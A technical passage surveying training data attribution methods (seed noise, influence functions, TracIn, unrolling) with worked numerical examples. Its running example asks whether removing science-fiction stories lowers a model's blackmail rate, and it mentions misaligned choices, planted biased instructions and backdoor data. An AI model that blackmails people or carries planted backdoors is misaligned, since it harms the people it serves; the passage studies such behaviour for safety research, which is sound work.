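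The same test gave high values for larger models and datasets. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, a larger pretrained network, and when only batch order varied, its mean was 0.786 on the MNIST pictures and 0.777 on CIFAR-10. For a two-layer network trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits, the mean was 0.761 over a sample of 1,000 pairs. They also report that a third layer raised the MNIST mean from 0.025 to 0.370. But the appendix lists 0.370 as a result with varying starting parameters, and the two-layer network already had a mean of 0.331 in that setting, so the extra layer may have made little difference.

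Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attributions only for pairs with little noise. They found such pairs in every experiment with the smaller networks, but almost none with the transformer. Anyone who follows this advice should confirm the chosen pairs with new seeds, because a valid test at the 5% level would select about 6,750 of the 135,000 MNIST pairs even if none had a real effect.

### Averaging over seeds

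An earlier experiment, in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021), tested whether the most influential examples are at least the same across seeds. K and Søgaard trained small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 training pictures, and the letter A from B, using about 800. They measured the leave-one-out effect of every training picture on each of 200 test pictures, and repeated this with different starting parameters.

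The rankings from two seeds were almost uncorrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.037 for the digits and 0.004 for the letters. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 19% of their pictures for the digits and 12% for the letters, compared with 10% expected by chance. Changing the data order or the batch size instead of the seed gave correlations of at most 0.116.

K and Søgaard concluded that a single leave-one-out effect is unsuitable as a gold standard for deep networks, and proposed the expected effect, an average over many seeds. To check whether this average is stable, they computed it twice, with 20 different models each time. For the digits, the rank correlation was 0.130 between the two averages, compared with 0.050 between single models. For the letters, the correlation stayed at zero. Averaging helped most of the approximate methods much more. For example, TracIn's correlation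 on the digits rose from 0.746 to 0.936.

Twenty seeds may have been too few. If 20 seeds give a correlation of 0.13, a standard formula for the reliability of averages suggests that reaching 0.9 would take about 1,200 seeds. This is a rough estimate because the formula is for ordinary correlations, and the correlation here is a rank correlation.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a signal exists. They trained a small network to predict a property of concrete, removed single examples, and compared the average outcome after retraining with the average that an attribution method predicted. The correlation was close to zero with few seeds but approached 90% as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. They conclude that leave-one-out is noisy but not broken. This seems right for their small network, though it doesn't show that retraining a large one with enough seeds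 is feasible.

Researchers who evaluate attribution methods now often average over random seeds. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines attribution by a model's behaviour averaged over the randomness of training. To test their method, Bae, Lin and colleagues retrained models on 100 random subsets of each dataset, using 100 seeds per subset for small regression tasks but only five for language tasks. Several methods scored better with more seeds, because noise in the retrained models limits how high any method can score.

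Scores from language models can be more stable than K and Søgaard's results suggest. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) fine-tuned language models twice, changing the starting parameters, data order and batch size together. Its estimates of each example's influence on itself were considerably more stable between runs. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds on data that included instructions written to bias the model's opinions. Their method's scores varied 64% less between seeds, relative to average score size, than those of LESS, a version of TracIn for language models.

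Neither experiment measured the actual effect of removing each example, so the scores could be stable but wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found a likely case of this in their MNIST experiment. When starting parameters varied, the mean p-value was 0.003 for a method that measures the angle between gradients, compared with 0.331 for retraining. They call such estimates overconfident.

### How many runs are enough

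Suppose that removing an example changes the loss by 0.01 on average, and that the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With independent seeds, the number of runs needed with the example, and again without it, is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.842)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = 2 \times 7.85 \times \left(\frac{0.1}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}570$$

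where σ is the standard deviation between runs, δ is the effect, and 1.96 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for the 5% level and 80% power. At four minutes per run, all 3,140 runs would take about nine GPU-days. Doing this for each of 50,000 examples would take about 600 GPU-years, even if all the comparisons shared the same 1,570 runs on the full data.

With the random subsets from the last section, the same 3,140 runs could provide estimates for all 50,000 examples, although of a different effect. The outcomes would also vary more, because both the subset and the seed would change between runs.

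The required number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so large removals need far fewer. Suppose the blackmail rate has a standard deviation of five points between runs. Detecting a drop from 40% to 39% would take about 390 runs with the data and 390 without it, while three of each would be enough to detect a drop from 40% to 15%. To test whether the science fiction is redundant, a researcher only has to check whether removing half of the stories lowers the rate by much less than removing all of them, which is possible with a handful of runs for each condition.

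In practice σ is unknown, and a pilot of a few runs gives only a rough estimate. After ten runs, σ could plausibly be 1.8 times the estimate, which would more than triple the number of runs needed. Testing each model on more prompts measures that model's blackmail rate more precisely, but it doesn't increase the number of runs.

Pairing runs by seed can reduce the cost. The researcher measures the same-seed effect for many seeds and averages the results. If ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes in a pair, the variance of the difference falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the number of pairs needed falls by the same factor:

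| Correlation between paired runs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,570 |
| 0.5 | 785 |
| 0.9 | 157 |
| 0.99 | 16 |

Pairing still estimates the average effect over seeds, but it often reduces the variance only slightly. Later training steps can amplify the small change caused by removing an example until the two models are no more alike than models trained with different seeds. The correlation within pairs is then close to zero, and the researcher again needs about 1,570 pairs.

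A pilot can show whether pairing is worthwhile, but it needs more than ten pairs, because with ten, two unrelated sets of outcomes can easily have a measured correlation of 0.5. Short fine-tuning runs that start from the same finished model probably benefit more from pairing than full training runs do, since the two models in each pair have less time to diverge.

### When the spread is the effect

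Two training examples can have the same average effect but differ in ways that matter to a developer. Panda and colleagues give the case of two that seem harmful. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the other has a 10% chance of raising it by one point and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is 0.1 points in both cases. A developer who will retrain once and wants a reliable gain should remove the first. One who will train ten models and keep the best might prefer to remove the second, because there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten will gain a full point.

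Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define distributional influence, which compares all the outcomes that training could produce with and without an example. They give three versions. Suppose that four runs with an example give the outcomes 4, 5, 5 and 6, and four runs without it give 2, 5, 5 and 8:

| Version | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean influence | Average outcome with the example minus the average without it | 0 |
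| Variance influence | Variance without the example minus the variance with it | 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 |
| Wasserstein influence | How far the outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other | 1.41 |

When each outcome is a single number, we calculate the Wasserstein influence by sorting both sets of outcomes, matching them in order, and taking the square root of the average squared difference. Here the differences are 2, 0, 0 and 2, so the result is √(8/4), or about 1.41. This version responds to shifts in the average as well as changes in the spread.

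They showed the difference by fitting curves to a small artificial dataset with one input and one output. For the test input they chose, removing the point x₃₀ shifted the average prediction the most. Removing x₃₁ shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, and x₃₁ had the largest Wasserstein influence. A ranking by mean influence would have understated the importance of x₃₁.

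Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ranked 20 random removals, each of 10% of the data, by each of the three versions of influence. For the concrete network, the top two removals by mean influence and the top two by Wasserstein influence overlapped by 47% on average. The overlap between the top two by mean and the top two by variance was only 8%, about what chance would give. Results were similar for a network trained on MNIST. Noise in the rankings may explain some of the disagreement, because a variance estimated from 50 runs, as these were, is typically off by about 20%.

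The Wasserstein distance between two sets of 50 runs will be above zero even when both sets are trained on identical data, so a researcher should also compare the distance after removing data with this baseline.

Panda and colleagues define influence as how easily someone could tell from a model's results whether it had trained on the example. They argue that because training combines many small steps, this can be described by a single number, μ, which is the distance between the centers of two bell curves in standard deviations. The effect of 0.01 in the planning example corresponds to a μ of 0.1. At that value, a rule for detecting models trained without the example would correctly flag only 6.1% of them if it wrongly flagged 5% of the models trained with it.

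Their argument may fail if training leads to a few distinct outcomes instead of a bell curve, as in their own example of a gain that appears one time in ten. Their algorithm also estimates μ from a single training run, using variation between stages of training instead of variation between runs. In the Llama experiment, the 20% of examples it ranked highest included over 60% of the planted biased instructions about Joe Biden, compared with 44% for LESS. This is evidence that the score is useful for finding bad data, but not that it matches the distribution that repeated retraining would produce.

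### Choosing how to treat the noise

Nguyen and colleagues say that attribution can't be used at all when no low-noise pairs exist. This is too strict as a general rule, because the average effect is still well defined, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues recovered it in a very noisy case by using enough seeds. But the advice is sound for someone who can do only a few training runs, because a few runs can't reveal a small effect.

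Fixing the seed, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, suits questions about one particular model, but it requires a complete record of the original run and hardware that can reproduce it. The effects it measures can also differ greatly between models. K and Søgaard retrained from the same starting parameters each time they removed a picture, which is close to fixing the seed, and the effects they measured were almost unrelated from one seed to the next.

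For a developer who will train a new model, the spread across training runs can matter as much as the average. If nine models in ten never resort to blackmail and the tenth does so in every test, the average rate is 10%, the same as if every model did so in a tenth of the tests. The documents whose removal would help might differ between the two cases.

Developers can rarely train a large model many times. If they can add a few runs, repeating the baseline is a good first use of them, because every removal can be compared with the same baseline runs. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the rate of misaligned choices was 14 points lower for the model trained on filtered data than for the baseline, with one run of each. If the rate has a standard deviation of five points between runs, a gap this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. If the standard deviation is ten points, it would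 arise about a third of the time. Three more baseline runs would take 60,000 H100-hours and give a first estimate of the standard deviation.

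## Estimating removal from the final model with influence functions

A developer who can't afford three more baseline runs can still use an influence function, which needs only the finished model and its training data. It estimates the effect of removing an example by calculating how the trained parameters would shift if that example had slightly less weight in the training loss. Each estimate comes from a single training run, so it doesn't include variation between runs, but a model trained with another seed may give a different estimate.

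### From a small reweighting to a full removal

Let J(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and let θ* be the parameters that minimise it. Koh and Liang begin by giving one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z;θ) instead. Call the new minimum θ_ε. The slope is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla J(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z;\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

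This equation holds for every small ε, so the left side stays at zero as ε changes, and its derivative with respect to ε is zero too. At ε = 0, that derivative gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z;\theta^*) = 0$$

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The first term is the change in J's slope as the minimum moves, and the second is the slope that the extra weight adds. Solving for the movement of the minimum gives

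$$\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z;\theta^*)$$

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n. The chain rule then converts the shift in the parameters into a change in the behaviour measure B:

$$\Delta_z \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla B(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\theta^*)$$

For the model trained on 2, 4 and 12, θ* is 6 and H is 2. The gradient of the loss on the 12 is 2(6 − 12) = −12. If the behaviour measure is the prediction itself, ∇B is 1, and the estimate is (1/3) × (1/2) × (−12) = −2, as given earlier. The true effect is −3.

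We can see where the error comes from by removing the 12 gradually. If the 12 has weight w and the other numbers keep a weight of 1, the best prediction is (6 + 12w)/(2 + w):

| Weight of the 12 | Exact prediction | Influence-function estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5.79 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 |

The prediction falls by 2 per unit of weight at first but by 4.5 at the end, because the total weight of the data shrinks. The influence function applies the initial rate until the weight reaches zero, so its estimate is too small. The error is smaller in larger datasets. For a mean of n numbers, the exact effect is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so with 1,000 numbers the estimate is only 0.1% too small.

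The estimate can be further off when the behaviour measure is curved. Suppose B is the squared error on a test value of 5. Its slope at θ = 6 is 2, and removing the 12 changes θ by an estimated −2, so the estimated effect on B is 2 × (−2) = −4. B actually rises from 1 to 4, an effect of +3. The estimate has the wrong sign and implies a squared error of 1 − 4 = −3, which is impossible.

The same derivation also estimates the effect of rewriting an example, by subtracting the shift for the old version from the shift for the new one. The estimate for changing the 12 to a 9 is −1, which is exact because the replacement doesn't change the curvature of the loss.

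Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the other examples' resistance to a removal. Suppose the removed example's gradient is 1 in each of two directions, and the loss has a curvature of 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Multiplying this gradient by the inverse Hessian gives 0.1 and 10. The parameters move a hundred times further in the second direction because moving that way barely raises the loss on the remaining data.

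Koh and Liang showed that the inverse Hessian matters using a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left this factor out, every training picture with the same label as the test picture appeared helpful. The full formula correctly identified many of these pictures as harmful.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires several conditions that neural networks usually violate:

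| Assumption | What goes wrong in a neural network | Usual substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The loss has one minimum | Retraining may reach a different one | None; the estimate describes the area around the trained parameters |
| Training reached the minimum | The slope isn't zero when training stops early | Treat the final parameters as if they were the minimum |
| The Hessian is invertible and curves upwards everywhere | Some directions have zero or negative curvature | Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix |
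| The loss has second derivatives | Some losses and activation functions have corners | A smooth approximation |
| The change is small | Removal takes an example's weight all the way to zero | None; the estimate extends a straight line |

A trained network's parameters can often move in some directions, called flat directions, without changing the loss. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), neural networks are known to have non-invertible Hessians for this reason. Damping replaces H with H + λI, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.1, the curvatures of 10 and 0.1 become 10.1 and 0.2, and the shifts fall from 0.1 to 0.099 and from 10 to 5. Damping therefore makes the calculation possible by shrinking the movement in flat directions, where it would otherwise be largest.

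The Gauss-Newton matrix deals with negative curvature. It keeps the curvature that comes from the loss as a function of the network's outputs and drops the curvature of the network itself:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} J_i^\top H_{y_i} J_i$$

Here Jᵢ contains the slopes of the outputs for example i with respect to the parameters, and H_{yᵢ} is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. If training stops at θ = 1 in the earlier model that predicts θ² for 2, 4 and 12, the true second derivative is −12, so the influence formula would wrongly predict that removing the 12 raises the prediction. The Gauss-Newton value is +8, which corrects the sign of the predicted change. At the minimum, both values are 48.

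Smoothing the loss can greatly improve influence estimates. When Koh and Liang tested a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a corner, the influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removal. When they calculated influence with a smooth version of the loss, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual effects.

Even when the Hessian is well behaved, an example that the model fits exactly has zero gradient and therefore zero estimated influence, however much the model learned from it. In the two-parameter case where cold-start and warm-start retraining disagreed, the influence function gives example B an effect of 0, as warm-start retraining does.

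### Avoiding the full Hessian

A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹² entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by calculating the product of the inverse Hessian and ∇B directly. They do this only once per query, then multiply the result by each training example's gradient.

LiSSA approximates the inverse-Hessian-vector product in small steps, each of which multiplies the Hessian by a single vector. In one dimension, where the Hessian is a number h, it works like the series 1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …, which holds for h between 0 and 2. If h is 0.5, ten terms give 1.998, and the correct answer is 2. If h is 0.001, a hundred terms give only about 95, and the correct answer is 1,000. Stopping early therefore underestimates the shift in flat directions, where h is small, much as extra damping would.

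K-FAC instead approximates the matrix with one that is easy to invert. It treats each layer separately and assumes that the layer's inputs vary independently of the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, K-FAC replaces a matrix of 10¹² entries with two matrices of a million entries each. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which requires another pass through the data. LiSSA can approach the right answer for its chosen matrix if it runs long enough, but more computation doesn't make K-FAC or EK-FAC exact.

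### The fragility results

Koh and Liang first tested influence functions on logistic regression for handwritten digits, where predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They also tried a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not finished converging and whose Hessian had negative curvature. With damping, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential training images. They measured the actual changes by retraining from the already trained parameters (a warm start), which an influence function should match better than other kinds of retraining.

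Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked whether this success extended to other networks. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because it allowed them to use a network small enough that they could calculate the exact Hessian. They trained the network for 60,000 steps, then removed one example at a time and retrained for 7,500 steps, starting from the trained parameters each time. Using the top sixth of the training examples, they calculated rank correlations between the estimated and actual effects of removal on the test flower with the highest loss.

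With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the correlation was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation fell to 0.508 even with damping. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. Replacing the exact Hessian calculation with a stochastic approximation made little difference, so the calculation method was not the main problem.

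Basu and colleagues then tested larger networks on pictures. For each test picture, they retrained without each of the 40 training pictures that had the highest estimated influence. The table gives the correlations for some of these networks:

| Network and data | Highest-loss test picture | Median-loss test picture | Highest-loss picture, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, MNIST | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
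| LeNet, MNIST | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50, MNIST | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The choice of test picture could matter as much as the network. In a separate experiment with the small CNN, rank correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test pictures. They were much lower for training pictures with modest estimated influence than for those with the highest. Weight decay usually improved the estimates, but those for VGG13 on CIFAR-10 were better without it.

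On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test pictures. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because the retraining was unreliable too. When Basu and colleagues continued training on all the data for two more epochs (passes through the data), the loss on one test picture fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one of 1.2 million pictures.

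Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different starting parameters. They found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the correlations, and suggested that the earlier result came from a lack of repetition. But they retrained only the last layer and calculated influence only for its parameters. When the earlier layers are fixed, the loss is convex in those parameters at any depth, so this test probably understates any harm from depth.

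Epifano and colleagues also criticised the measurements. In two of their experiments, the estimated and actual effects had rank correlations of about 0.85, but the estimates matched the actual effects closely in one and deviated substantially in the other. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly for Iris but jumped around for MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network was leaving its original minimum. These are good reasons to doubt some of the reported failures. However, Epifano and colleagues also found poor correlations for larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so their work weakens the claims about depth and width more than it restores confidence in the estimates.

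### Five differences from retraining

Bae and colleagues split the gap between influence estimates and retraining into the five parts mentioned earlier by changing the retraining objective one piece at a time until it became the influence function calculation.

We can do the same with the three numbers. Suppose training stopped at θ = 5.5 instead of 6, that the damping is λ = 1, and that we want to estimate the prediction without the 12:

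| Step | What changes | Prediction without the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Retrain from the original starting point | 3.00 |
| Warm start | Start from 5.5 instead | 3.00 |
| Proximity | Penalise moving away from 5.5 | 4.07 |
| Non-convergence | Treat 5.5 as if training had finished there | 3.64 |
| Linearisation | Extend a straight line from 5.5 | 4.06 |
| Solver | Stop an iterative solver after five steps of size 0.1 | 4.30 |

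The warm start makes no difference here because the loss has a single minimum. Proximity matters because damping is equivalent to adding (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² to the loss, which penalises moving away from the final parameters θₛ. Some of the differences cancel, so the final estimate can be good even if some steps are inaccurate.

Bae and colleagues measured each difference by how much it changed a network's outputs on the training data. They tested several kinds of network, including an autoencoder, image classifiers and a small language model. In most of them, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller than the other three differences. For the language model, which they stopped training after ten epochs to avoid overfitting, non-convergence contributed the most.

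They therefore proposed judging influence functions against the modified objective from the earlier comparison, which includes the first three changes but not the last two. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\, f(\theta_s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

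Here f is the network's output and arg min means the parameters that make the expression smallest. The first term penalises changing the network's predictions on the training data. The second rewards a higher loss on the removed example z, and the third keeps the parameters close to their final values. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new output y is from the old output yₛ:

$$D_i(y,y_s) = L(y,t_i) - L(y_s,t_i) - \nabla_y L(y_s,t_i)^\top (y-y_s)$$

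where tᵢ is the correct answer for example i. If the loss is squared error, D simplifies to (y − yₛ)² and the correct answers drop out. The existing network then becomes the best possible fit by definition, even if its training stopped early.

Influence-function estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with leave-one-out retraining for logistic regression, but 0.032 for a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network. When Bae and colleagues compared the perceptron's estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead, the correlation was 0.974.

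They also tested what affects each difference. More weight decay reduced all five. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap, so it can make the calculation more accurate while moving its target further from ordinary retraining. Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error, and depth had no strong relationship with any of the five, which conflicts with the earlier fragility results. Removing more of the data sharply increased the linearisation error, so the method is poorly suited to estimating the effect of removing a category as large as science fiction.

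### Whether the new question is useful

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than the effect of retraining without an example. This explains the failures well, but the correlation of 0.974 between the estimates and the PBRF is partly a result of how they defined the PBRF, which includes all of the influence function's simplifications except linearisation and the solver. The high correlation shows that the errors from those two are small, but not that the PBRF is useful to know.

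The PBRF may be better than retraining for some purposes. For example, if training was stopped early, the PBRF excludes the effect of extra training, which warm-start retraining includes.

Influence functions are also suitable for finding wrong labels. The estimates don't need to match retraining for this, because they are only used to choose which labels a person will check. *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a test from Bae and colleagues' appendix in which they changed 10% of MNIST labels. About 60% of the mislabelled examples were among the 10% with the largest estimated influence on themselves, compared with 10% expected by chance.

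A commenter on the post objected that learning an example and later learning to do badly on it "is not equivalent to never learning anything directly about it". The objection seems right for causal claims about training. A model might learn a general expectation about AIs from one story, and other stories might then reinforce it. The PBRF starts from the model that already has this expectation and penalises changes to its predictions on the other stories. It could therefore attribute almost no effect on blackmail to the first story, even if training without that story from the start would have produced a different model.

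A similar exchange took place in the comments on *Influence functions why what and how*, a post explaining the method. One reader asked why anyone interpreting a model should care about the proximal objective when the real interest was leave-one-out retraining. The reply was that the approximation does lose information, and would miss data that had caused a sudden change in the model during training, but that retraining from a point near the final model can still show what kind of information the model draws from its data. The evidence given came from language models, where the most influential passages shared short runs of words with the query in small models and broader themes in large ones.

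This is evidence that influence functions find related text, but it doesn't show that removing the text would change the model. The first post is more cautious and recommends using influence functions to form hypotheses about which changes to a dataset would change behaviour. That is a sensible use for the science-fiction claim, because a high influence score could help a researcher decide which stories to remove in a small retraining experiment. A low score, however, would not rule out that a story had mattered early in training.

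### How much better solvers help

More recent experiments found that reducing the solver error helps more than we might expect from Bae and colleagues' decomposition, where that error was small. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASTRA, which combines EK-FAC with the iterative method that LiSSA uses.

In the earlier example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the iterative method with a step size of 0.1 solves the steep direction in one step, but each step removes only 1% of the remaining error in the flat direction. More than a third of that error remains after 100 steps, and a much larger step size would make the steep direction unstable. If EK-FAC inaccurately estimates the curvatures as 8 and 0.2, dividing the step in each direction by its estimated curvature still makes the two directions behave similarly.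 With a step size of 0.5, less than 1% of the error then remains in either direction after 20 steps. ASTRA uses the EK-FAC approximation only to choose its steps, so EK-FAC's errors don't determine the final answer.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while the ordinary iterative method can take thousands. They evaluated it with the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual behaviour of models retrained on random subsets of the data, in this case 100 halves. ASTRA improved on EK-FAC in almost every setting and scored about 0.5 in many of them. Averaging the estimates from models trained with different seeds often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where EK-FAC scored 0.25 and ASTRA with averaging scored 0.6. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional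 layers, so ASTRA had more error to correct.

Part of the explanation may be that the two groups measured error differently. Wang and colleagues found that restricting the estimates to high-curvature directions lowered the estimates' scores considerably, so flat directions matter for predicting retraining. But Bae and colleagues measured the network's outputs on its training data, which barely change when the parameters move in a flat direction. A solver error in such a direction could look negligible in their decomposition and still affect predictions on new inputs. Bae and colleagues also used LiSSA, while Wang and colleagues' main comparison was with EK-FAC, which has different errors.

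In the case where ASTRA helped most, the score rose from 0.25 to 0.6, a little under half of the distance to a perfect score. The score is for removing half of the data, so it doesn't show that estimates for single examples improved by the same amount. Even with a perfect solver, the other differences from retraining would remain.

Tests of the curvature approximation give mixed results. In a controlled classification experiment, *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong and Mlodozeniec, 2025) found that more accurate approximations consistently gave better attributions. Most of the error came from K-FAC's inaccurate curvature values, which EK-FAC corrects. But *Under the Influence* (2026), which compares attribution methods on language models, found that the correction did not clearly improve attribution and used plain K-FAC. It worked with compressed gradients, and the compression may have discarded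 some of the detail that the correction would otherwise improve.

Some researchers avoid the Hessian because it takes so much computation. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) instead uses the cosine similarity between gradients at the final checkpoint to look for training examples that make a language model give harmful replies. This omits the Hessian term that Koh and Liang needed to recognise harmful training examples with the same label as the test example. Cosine similarity also compares only the directions of the gradients and ignores their size, so the scores can rank examples for a retraining test but can't estimate how much removing one would reduce harmful replies.

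## Following an example's effect through a training run

An influence function uses only the finished model, so it gives a document the same score whether the model trained on it in the first hour or the last. Unrolling follows the document's effect from the step that used it to the end of the run. It requires a record of the run or the ability to repeat it exactly, but it doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

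### How a small change grows or fades

Suppose we slightly reduce the weight of example z throughout training. Let r with subscript t be the resulting change in the parameters after t steps, per unit of weight removed. It starts at zero, because both runs begin with the same parameters. Differentiating the update rule for stochastic gradient descent gives a recursion, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues write as

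$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, r_t + \frac{\eta_t}{|b|}\,\delta_t\,\nabla L(z;\theta_t)$$

where H with subscript t is the Hessian of the batch's average loss, I is the identity matrix, and δ is 1 if the batch contains z and 0 if it doesn't. The last term is the new change that comes from using z at this step. The first term carries forward the change from earlier steps. Later batches alter that change even when they don't contain z, because training now computes their gradients at slightly different parameters.

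In one dimension the Hessian is a single number h, and each later step multiplies the change by 1 − ηh. The table follows a disturbance of 0.0001 with a learning rate of 0.1:

| Curvature h | Multiplier per step | Disturbance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.9 | 0.000000003 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| +21 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

With a curvature of +1, the two runs converge to the same minimum. With −1, they are near a maximum and move away from each other. A curvature of +21 also separates them, because each step overshoots the minimum and ends further from it than it began. A large network has a different curvature in each direction, and these curvatures change during training, so later steps can erase an early document's effect in some directions and magnify it in others.

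### What TracIn leaves out

TracIn, described earlier as a method for finding mislabelled and poisoned data, also follows the training run. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed tracking how the loss on a test input changes each time training uses a given example. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that this method keeps the training set fixed and divides the change in loss during the run among the examples. In the ideal version, each batch contains one example, so each change in the test loss is assigned to one example and the shares add up to the total change.

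Real training uses larger batches, so the practical version estimates the shares from gradients at a few saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{c} \eta_c\, \nabla L(z';\theta_c)^\top \nabla L(z;\theta_c)$$

where z′ is the test input and c runs over the checkpoints.

Even exact shares don't show what would have happened without the example. Each of the two copies of example B from earlier halves the distance between θ₂ and 1 whenever training uses it. If we divide up the movement of θ₂ in this way, the copy that comes first in each pass gets two thirds and the other gets one third. Yet removing either copy changes the final θ₂ by only about 0.001. The shares seem a reasonable measure of each example's contribution, which leave-one-out effects miss, but they poorly predict the effect of deleting an example.

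As an estimate of removal, TracIn amounts to dropping the Hessian from the recursion. We can see the consequence in the model trained on 2, 4 and 12, starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 and all three numbers in every batch. The actual effect here comes from repeating the run with a weight of zero on the 12:

| Training steps | Actual effect of removing the 12 | Unrolling | TracIn's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
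| 1 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 10 | −3.07 | −2.32 | −5.79 |
| 100 | −3.00 | −2.00 | −42.00 |

After the parameter reaches 6, the 12 still pulls it up at every step, and the other two numbers pull it back down. TracIn adds up all of the 12's pulls, so its sum keeps growing as long as training continues. Unrolling also accounts for the opposing pulls, so its estimate settles at −2, the same value the influence function gives. TracIn can still rank examples well if its sums are too large by similar factors, which may be why it found the planted backdoor data so reliably.

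### Five assumptions, and the one that fails over time

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions behind influence functions and TracIn:

1. The loss is convex, so each choice of data weights leads to one set of final parameters. They prove that this isn't necessary. If the gradient is zero at the final parameters and the Hessian is invertible, the reweighted loss has another such point nearby, and the usual formula estimates where it is.
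2. Inverting the Hessian is numerically stable. In their image classifier, the most negative curvature was about −5, while the regularisation was about 0.0001, far too little to correct it. Working only in the directions with the largest curvature avoids the problem.
3. The path of training doesn't matter. Retraining may never reach the nearby point, so a method has to follow the path.
4. The steps of the path add up independently. This is TracIn's assumption, and including the Hessian corrects it.
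5. A small change in weight causes a proportionately small change in the final parameters. They found no remedy for this one in long runs.

For the fourth assumption, they derive the missing term. If ε is extra weight on z at every step, then

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\varepsilon} = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,\nabla L(z;\theta_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t H_t\,\frac{d\theta_t}{d\varepsilon}$$

TracIn keeps only the first sum, whose value doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The second sum makes each step depend on the ones before it.

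For the fifth, they prove a bound on how far apart two runs can drift when one of them gives some examples extra weight ε:

$$\lVert\theta_{\varepsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\rVert \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon\,S\left(1+e^{2AS}\right), \qquad S=\sum_{t<T}\eta_t$$

C limits how much the extra weight changes the gradient, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient change as the parameters move. With 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, S is 10. If A is 1, the exponential is about 485 million, so the bound allows far more growth than the factor of 14,000 in the one-dimensional example.

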